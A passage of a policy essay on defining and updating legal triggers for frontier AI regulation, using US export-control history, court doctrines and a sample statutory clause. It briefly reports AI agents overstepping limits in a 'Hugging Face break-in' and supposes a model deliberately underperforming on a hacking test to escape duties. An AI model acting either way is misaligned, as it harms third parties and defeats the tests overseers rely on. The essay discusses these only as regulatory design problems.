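Even the new wording did not settle what counts as an embryo. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that mimic early embryos. The regulator, the HFEA, says these are not the same as human embryos, and a review described in Progress Educational Trust's *Governance and law reform proposals for stem cell based embryo models* recommended explicitly excluding them from the legal definition. An AI law could have the same problem with the word "model". More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and a trigger based on testing one model at a time could miss a danger that appears only when many copies work together.

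## Who may change a trigger, and how fast

US export controls on computers show how advances in technology can make a number in a regulation outdated. In 1992, the Commerce Department began to treat any computer faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as a high-performance computer that needed an export licence. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, gives both figures.

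### Eight thresholds in ten years

The controls existed because fast computers can help a country refine nuclear weapons or manage a battlefield. From 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the speed above which exporters needed a licence to sell to those countries. The first two rows predate the tiers.

| Set or announced | Military customers (MTOPS) | Civilian customers (MTOPS) | When the matching notification level took effect |
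|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | – |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | Early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The last column reflects a law that Congress passed in November 1997, which Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces as later amended. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Other agencies then had ten days to object in writing. If any did, the exporter needed a licence; otherwise the export could go ahead. The president could change the notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days.

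That wait was too long for the pace of the industry. In July 1999, the Clinton administration promised to review the levels every six months, so each new notification level took effect at about the time the next one was due. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), a company could sell China a 25,000-MTOPS computer without a licence from October 2000, but until late February 2001 it still had to notify the government. The notification level then rose to 28,000, where it stayed for only about three weeks. Congress had cut the wait to 60 days, and the next level, 85,000, took effect on March 20, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter in a Commerce Department report.

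The wait gave Congress time to examine the president's reasons. Each report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the faster machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly found the reports incomplete, in reviews from *Export Controls* (1999) to *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The thresholds rose anyway, because Congress had required an explanation but had not made a poor one grounds for blocking the change.

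The January 2002 increase had the weakest support. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), it began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president's report predicted that 32-processor servers running at about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO asked all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. Commerce officials said they had not studied foreign supply because the industry had already made its case informally.

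The president's report left out a better argument for the 2002 increase, which was that buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had found that clusters of ordinary parts reached 70,000 MTOPS when the licence threshold was 28,000. The State Department later defended the increase with this argument. But a Defense Department analysis had concluded in October 2001 that clusters did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer. Congress could have weighed the two views if the report had presented them.

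### Replacing the measure

Raising the MTOPS threshold took months, but replacing the metric took more than a decade. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

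MTOPS counted short, simple operations that cheap chips had become very good at, which overstated the scientific power of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with "adjusted peak performance" (APP), which the Wassenaar countries had agreed on the previous December:

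APP = (*W*₁ × *R*₁) + (*W*₂ × *R*₂) + … + (*W*ₙ × *R*ₙ)

Here *R* is a processor's peak speed, in trillions of high-precision additions and multiplications per second. *W* is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The sum is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the licence threshold became 0.75 WT.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), also from BIS, works through examples. A 2.6-gigahertz processor that completes two operations per cycle has an *R* of 0.0052, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 such processors scores about 1.6, more than twice the threshold. A cluster of 256 four-processor servers connected through a standard network has the same number of equally fast processors but scores only 0.00624, because the formula counts a single server. BIS had stopped trying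 to control clusters, some of which China had already built, and concentrated on specialised machines that few companies made.

The new measure needed updating too. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the threshold after a Wassenaar agreement of December 2009, then raised it again in 2016.

The 1997 law let the president set another "composite theoretical performance level", which on its face meant another number in the old measure. An AI statute that lets an agency adjust only a training-compute figure would have the same weakness. The agency could move the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 but might have no power to add a test of hacking ability if compute stopped being informative.

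### How long each route takes

A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take and answer public comments, and publish a final version. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that this takes from several months to several years, and the rule usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later. If the rule has large economic effects, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months. If the whole process takes 18 months and the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, a compute threshold that was right at the start will be about 30 times too high when it takes effect.

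An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", when following them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". BIS used this exception in October 2023 to drop the usual 30-day delay for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period in the statute or set a deadline for the final rule.

Export controls move faster because the ordinary rulemaking requirements do not apply to military or foreign-affairs functions. President Clinton announced the 28,000-MTOPS threshold on August 3, 2000, and the rule appeared ten weeks later, on October 13, with no formal comment period. Officials can act in a day by sending an "is informed" letter. The process can still take years if they seek agreement from other countries, as they did for most Section 1758 technologies. A domestic duty to test models or report incidents would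 not ordinarily qualify for the exemption.

In the European Union, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a measure that changes a detail of a law without a full legislative vote. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. It consults national experts and usually publishes a draft for four weeks of comment. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Once a draft exists, an uncontroversial change takes about four months, unless both bodies approve it early.

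The Commission had not used this power by late July 2026, despite calls to raise the threshold, and the amended Act still set it at 10^25. The delay does less harm than it would in California, because a European developer whose model exceeds the threshold can already argue that the model is too weak to count.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department considers technical developments, the thresholds in other laws, and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply. It sends recommendations to the legislature but cannot change the threshold. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. By then, on Ho's best guess, developers would need only a tenth as much compute to build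 a model as capable as one trained when the department reported.

Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same figure of 10^26. A shared number makes compliance easier while it lasts. But if California lowers its threshold, the others will not follow automatically, so a developer could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

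### How far an agency may define "frontier model"

Federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over motors. Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", and in 2010 the department defined the term to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court ruled for the department because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. A court today would compare the two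 definitions and choose the better one. If Congress passed a law on "frontier models" without saying who may define them, a developer could likewise challenge any number an agency picked.

Congress can avoid most of this uncertainty by expressly telling an agency to define the term. Even if it doesn't, an agency can win in court if the statute's words cover the new product. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treated some gun-making kits as firearms. The statute covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire, and a beginner had turned one kit into a working gun in 21 minutes. "May readily be converted" is close to Biden's phrase "could be easily modified", so similar wording might help a regulator cover a model whose refusals a beginner can remove.

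A second obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under it, an agency that claims a power of great "economic or political significance" needs clear authority from Congress. Suppose a statute lets BIS set the "technical conditions" for licensing frontier models, and BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then somebody invents a kind of AI that needs very little compute, and BIS adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly approved this expansion. Justice Elena Kagan gave the best reply in her *West Virginia* dissent, where she argued that Congress sometimes uses broad words because it knows that circumstances will change.

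The major questions doctrine may also affect rules that involve foreign affairs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports during an emergency did not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine and refused to exempt emergencies or foreign affairs from it. The other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

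The nondelegation doctrine is a smaller threat. It forbids Congress to delegate its legislative power, but a statute is valid if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund that subsidises phone and internet service and declined to adopt a stricter test, though many lawyers had expected it to after Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for one in 2019.

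A statute could address all three doctrines in one sentence. It might say that the Commerce Secretary "shall define 'frontier model', and may change the number, the quantity it measures, or both, to cover general-purpose models that could help cause" a list of stated harms. The instruction to define the term addresses *Loper Bright*. Permission to change the measure makes it harder to argue that Congress had only compute in mind, and the list of harms supplies the intelligible principle. The drawback is that an unelected official gains wide control over which companies the law covers.

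### Pressure to loosen

Each increase in the MTOPS threshold loosened the controls. Most were sensible, since no government could have kept desktop computers out of China. But companies that want a threshold raised have money at stake and engineers who can supply the figures, while the people it protects rarely know that anyone is reviewing it. A regulator that can act in ten weeks without public comment may hear only from the companies. Comment periods slow a regulator down, but they let outsiders dispute claims such as the one about the ten server makers.

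Procedures can also make it easier to loosen a rule than to tighten it. Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 required agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one they propose, with exceptions for areas such as national security. An agency might therefore have to identify ten other rules to repeal if it extended a domestic AI rule to more models, but would not have to if it narrowed the rule.

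The 1997 computer law, by contrast, made it faster to add restrictions on countries than to remove them. The president could add a country to the restricted tier immediately but had to wait 120 days after reporting to Congress to remove one. The president could not remove nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, such as China and Russia, at all. An AI statute could similarly let an agency tighten a threshold immediately but require published evidence and a waiting period before loosening one.

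Tightening a trigger quickly is also risky, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026. A fast change is easier to defend if it expires after a few months unless the agency completes an ordinary rulemaking. Failing to meet the evidence requirement should also have a consequence. If the 1997 law had kept the old level in force until the president's report covered all three subjects, GAO's findings would have been much harder to ignore.

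### Indexes, expiry dates and defaults

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that any compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. The fastest is an index, a formula in the law that changes the threshold automatically. Suppose Congress had taken the 1996 threshold of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian customers and indexed it to double every two years, the rate at which Gordon Moore predicted in 1975 that the number of transistors on a chip would grow. The threshold would have reached 28,000 in January 2000, seven months before the government announced that figure, and 56,000 in January 2002, when the government raised the actual threshold to 190,000. The index would have spared exporters some delay and given the industry less to lobby for, but it would not have addressed clusters.

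AI has no equally settled trend to follow. The same article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. An index that halved a threshold of 10^26 at that rate would bring it to about 6 × 10^24 after three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would then be about 60 times too high. If it only halved each year, the threshold would be half what it should be. Indexing to inflation can rely on an official price statistic, but no government publishes a similar statistic for the efficiency of AI training.

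Regulators can instead base a fixed threshold on a short-term forecast. In 2005, the Wassenaar countries set a lower threshold of 0.04 WT for software and technology related to computers, because chipmakers expected to produce processors of 0.0384 WT by the end of 2007. This gave the threshold about two years of useful life, but it also relied on information from the companies that the controls affected.

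A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to force a fresh decision, but legislatures sometimes fail to make one. When the Export Administration Act, the main law behind US export controls, expired in August 1994, President Clinton kept its regulations in force under emergency powers, so the decision to renew them moved from Congress to the president. The Bureau of Export Administration lists a renewal every August through 2000. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, until 2018.

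The EU set a less strict expiry date on the Commission's power to amend its threshold. The power lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. This gives them a regular chance to withdraw the power, and the Commission keeps it if there is a deadlock.

Any deadline for an agency also needs a default in case the agency misses it. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have required a state agency to set new compute thresholds by January 2027. If the agency missed the date, the original threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force until the agency acted. Biden's executive order worked similarly, and its placeholder of 10^26 was still in use when President Trump revoked the order 15 months after it was issued. Keeping the old number avoids a gap in the law, but a developer just below an outdated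 threshold benefits for as long as the agency delays.

A legislature could reverse that incentive by making the index the default. An agency would have to review the threshold each year and could set it at any number it could justify, but if it missed the deadline, the threshold would automatically fall by half. Developers just below the threshold would then have a reason to help the agency finish on time. The automatic figure might well be wrong, but the agency could correct it whenever it completed its review.

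## Combining triggers, tested on five cases

A compute threshold doesn't measure whether a model can break into a power company, even if an annual review lowers the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Only a test can determine that, and testing every model thoroughly would cost too much. Several proposals therefore combine triggers. An inexpensive measurement determines which developers must test and report, and the test results determine which models face restrictions.

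### A cheap filter, then a test

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, describes this two-stage design. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government would restrict only the models whose results justified it. Without the threshold, start-ups would have to run expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger.

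Suppose thoroughly testing a model costs $300,000 and developers release 1,000 new models a year. Testing them all would cost $300 million, while testing only 30 selected by a filter would cost $9 million. The $291 million saving is worthwhile only if testing the other 970 would have prevented less than $291 million of harm. That is probably true while small models can do little damage, but probably false once some of them can hack.

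The article's claim was similarly limited to noticing a dangerous ability when it first appears. It did not cover what to do once the ability spreads to smaller models. Its example also shows how a filter can miss that first appearance. The article suggested a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need. By Epoch AI's estimate, a drafter who chose 10^26 on this advice would have missed GPT-5.

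Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from a similar filter and makes the duties stricter as the risks grow. Developers could at first have to notify the government before a large training run, then submit a structured argument that the run is safe, and later get approval. After training, regulators could use independent tests to decide whether to allow a release or require more safeguards first. Belfield assumes that capability will keep rising with compute, and concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if it didn't.

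The remedies can then follow the evidence, so that a mistake costs little when the evidence is weak.

| Evidence | Remedy | Cost to the developer if the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate that training will pass the filter | Notify, test and protect the weights | Staff time and the price of the tests |
| A test result too close to call | Run stronger tests or adopt safeguards | Some weeks of delay |
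| A confirmed dangerous ability | Show that the safeguards work before release | Possibly months of lost sales |
| An attack, or a working way around the safeguards | Suspend the model for a fixed period | All sales during the suspension |

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would replace the compute filter with a test of the developer. They suggest that duties could begin when a company's annual spending on AI research or on computing power passes a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change too quickly for regulators to write rules for each one.

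One of their arguments is that training compute is becoming harder to define. When a run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, legislators must decide whether to count the lost work. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. And if a large model discovers a more efficient design, a small model using it may owe its ability to computation that nobody counts. Legislators could settle each question, but two states might settle them differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

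They also argue that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company may fail to guard its secret training methods or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A company-based trigger can cover this conduct, along with models that the company never releases. Under such a trigger, OpenAI would have had duties during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, whatever the status of the model involved.

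A spending threshold also has good timing, because a company can forecast its research budget before the year begins. Accountants can then check what the company spent. But a bank might spend $1 billion on fraud-detection software, so the threshold needs a second condition to exclude companies that build nothing near the frontier.

The more serious gap is that a spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would also exempt a start-up with a dangerous model. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for SB 1047, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $6.5 million in chip time. Research, failed runs and salaries add a great deal, but a small company can avoid much of that expense by copying known methods.

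California's SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold, so only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Revenue is a worse test than spending, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. According to Lawfare, start-ups also dispute that such revenue thresholds protect them from extra compliance costs. They may be right if large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

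Anthropic proposed a federal version in June 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). The spending test makes it possible to cover a laboratory that has no sales. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have been exempt because it fell below the compute threshold, even though OpenAI is one of the largest developers. A spending test alone would have extended OpenAI's duties to that model.

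### Definitions relative to the best model

A filter can also use performance directly. In their January 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies, Brundage and colleagues count systems up to a year behind the best as frontier. All frontier developers would get a basic audit, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. The companies closest to the best would get a deeper audit, with more access to confidential information and a review of the whole organisation. The proposal also includes two stricter levels that nobody can yet carry out.

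Their audits have their own triggers. A new release or a serious incident would prompt another review, and a conclusion would lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stopped being true. For example, an approval that assumed the model had no internet access would end on the day the developer connected it.

To apply the one-year definition, a regulator could publish the best score from twelve months earlier and count every model that reaches it. GPT-5 had passed Kimi K2.5's score 173 days before Kimi K2.5 came out, so Kimi K2.5 would have counted as a frontier model for 192 days, until GPT-5's score was a year old. Like other moving thresholds, this one is better suited to assigning scarce auditors than to requiring safeguards.

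### Amodei's outline

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five elements for a law on frontier AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls them an early outline and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Parekh's newsletter summary, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the duties would fall only on companies at or near the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

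| Duty | What would trigger it | What a drafter would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's risks | A frontier model enters training or internal use | "Frontier" |
| Submit to tests by the government or a licensed outsider | The company has a frontier model | Which results justify blocking a release or a training run |
| Admit evaluators who have access like an employee's | The company is at or near the frontier | How near |
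| Wait before using a model to improve its successor | The model is significantly more capable | "Significantly", and which research counts as improving a successor |
| Halt training or deployment | The model reaches a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | The threshold, and what counts as matching |

The outline therefore mixes triggers based on companies, models and capabilities. In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) explains that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. Parekh describes the powers to block training as close to a licence to train.

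Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety work can continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate, and assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half, enough time for a legislature to act.

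David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the outline "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the duties impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million compliance bill is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 50% for one that earns $10 million.

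But a law limited to frontier models wouldn't impose that cost on most small companies. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if every customised copy of a frontier model counted as a new frontier model. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and alter. Limiting the law to frontier models answers Sacks's objection but also exempts those small models.

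Other critics support regulation but don't trust AI companies to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture.

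Two of his positions count against the charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would not let compliance protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Both would cost Anthropic money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal of the same year specified the override of state laws far more fully than its thresholds, its measurement methods or the bodies that would do the assessing.

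Those unfinished parts could still allow capture. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers hire at least one qualified evaluator themselves. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so a statute should specify who assigns the evaluator as well as what the evaluator looks for.

### A model clause

The following clause is illustrative, and its figures are starting points for debate. It names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI-testing body, as the tester. It is meant to prevent attacks that cut off a city's electricity and biological attacks that kill many people.

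1. **Filter.** A developer must notify the Center if it expects to train a model with 10^25 or more operations. It must also do so if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year and its model is no more than a year behind the best, on an index that the Center publishes every quarter. It must test the model on computers with no internet connection before using it for anything else.
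2. **Capability.** A model is dangerous if, with its safeguards off and after up to $1 million of further training, it does either of two things without human help or with a novice's. It takes control of at least 20 of 40 simulated power-company networks that have no live defenders, or it raises by half the success rate of people with a basic science degree at planning a biological weapon, compared with the best AI models of 2023.
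3. **Tester.** The Center runs the test or assigns a licensed laboratory, and developers pay into a common fund. A model that takes over fewer than 14 networks and passes the biology test has no further duties. One that takes over 14 to 19 must adopt safeguards or undergo stronger tests. The developer of a dangerous model must satisfy the Center that its safeguards work before releasing it.
4. **Emergency power.** The Commerce Secretary may suspend any model for up to 60 days on written evidence that it could cause comparable harm. The order must give the evidence and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary may not renew it on the same evidence.
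5. **Review.** The Center must review the figures and tests by January 31 each year, and may replace what they measure. If it misses the date, the compute threshold falls by half.

The $1 million budget gives testers a limit that Biden's phrase "easily modified" lacked. The range from 14 to 19 allows for test error, though a model that deliberately fails could still score below 14. The emergency paragraph responds to the letters of June 2026. The Institute for Law and AI says that emergency action without due process for the affected company is a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible.

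### The five cases

The cases below are invented. Chip time costs $2 an hour, as before, and a full set of tests costs $300,000.

| Case | Training operations | Chip time | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large translation model, harmless | 2 × 10^26 | $224 million | Spends $5 billion a year on AI |
| A small model distilled from a larger one, very good at hacking | 3 × 10^24 | $3.4 million | A start-up with 20 employees |
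| A model of protein sequences | 1.8 × 10^22 | $20,000 | A university laboratory |
| A general-purpose model with published weights | 3 × 10^25 | $34 million | Spends $300 million a year on AI |
| A model with an ability that no one foresaw | 10^26 | $112 million | Spends $5 billion a year on AI |

The filter catches the translation model. In testing, the model takes over two networks but fails to help with weapons, and its developer has no further duties. The tests add about 0.13% to the cost of the model's chip time, plus the cost of the delay. This over-inclusion is worth accepting, because raising the threshold above 2 × 10^26 to avoid it would let a small developer train a model the size of GPT-5 without telling anyone.

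The clause misses the distilled hacking model. Its training compute is too low, and its developer spends too little for the performance test to apply. The Secretary could suspend the model, but only after somebody noticed what it could do.

One remedy is a short automated hacking test for every model above 10^23 operations. If the test costs $5,000, screening the 201 models that Epoch AI has identified above that line would cost about $1 million. Sending one in ten for full tests would add $6 million. The government could afford this, but it would have to find hundreds of developers, many of them abroad, and Sacks's complaint about small custom models would become fair. Alternatively, the government could require large developers to report customers who seem to be copying their models. That would catch some distillation, but it would increase surveillance of customers and would miss distillation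 from a teacher model that anyone can download.

The protein model also falls outside the trigger, although the clause describes the harm it might cause. Covering it would require a separate threshold of about 10^22 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The tests would cost 15 times as much as the chip time for training. Few university laboratories could afford them, so the government would have to pay $30 million for every hundred models. A narrower filter could cover only models trained on data about viruses that infect people. Laboratories know their data before they begin training, just as companies know their compute, but the filter would miss a model that learned something dangerous from harmless-looking data.

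The open-weight model passes the filter, so the Center tests it before release. Suppose it takes control of 6 of the 40 networks, or 15%. The developer then has no further duties and publishes it. The release is a mistake, because the clause uses a pass mark meant for a model behind filters. In the earlier blackout example, publishing the weights lowered the pass mark from 50% to 2.5%, or one network in 40. At 15%, the extra risk of a blackout would be 0.6% a year, six times the limit. The Secretary's emergency power to suspend a service would not help, because published weights cannot be recalled.

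A second pass mark of one network would fix the arithmetic, but it would also stop the publication of almost any model with real hacking skill, including those that hospitals and small companies could run themselves to find their own weaknesses. Foreign developers could still publish, so if an American company withheld its weights while a Chinese one released an equally capable model, the United States would lose the benefits of the American release and gain little protection.

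The last case is a hypothetical model that can start a run on a bank by sending each depositor a different, convincing message. The developer notifies the Center and runs both tests, and the model does badly at each, so the clause covers the model without detecting this ability. If an evaluator later notices it, the Secretary has 60 days to act, provided that a banking panic counts as harm "comparable" to a blackout, which a court might dispute.

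Adding financial attacks to the list wouldn't help with the next unforeseen danger. A broader remedy is to make every model that passes the filter wait before release, because a wait doesn't require anyone to describe the danger in advance. Amodei would similarly make developers wait before using a new model to build the next. For a model expected to earn $6 billion a year, a 60-day wait would cost about $1 billion. It would help only if outsiders had access to the model and spent the time looking for abilities that no test covers.
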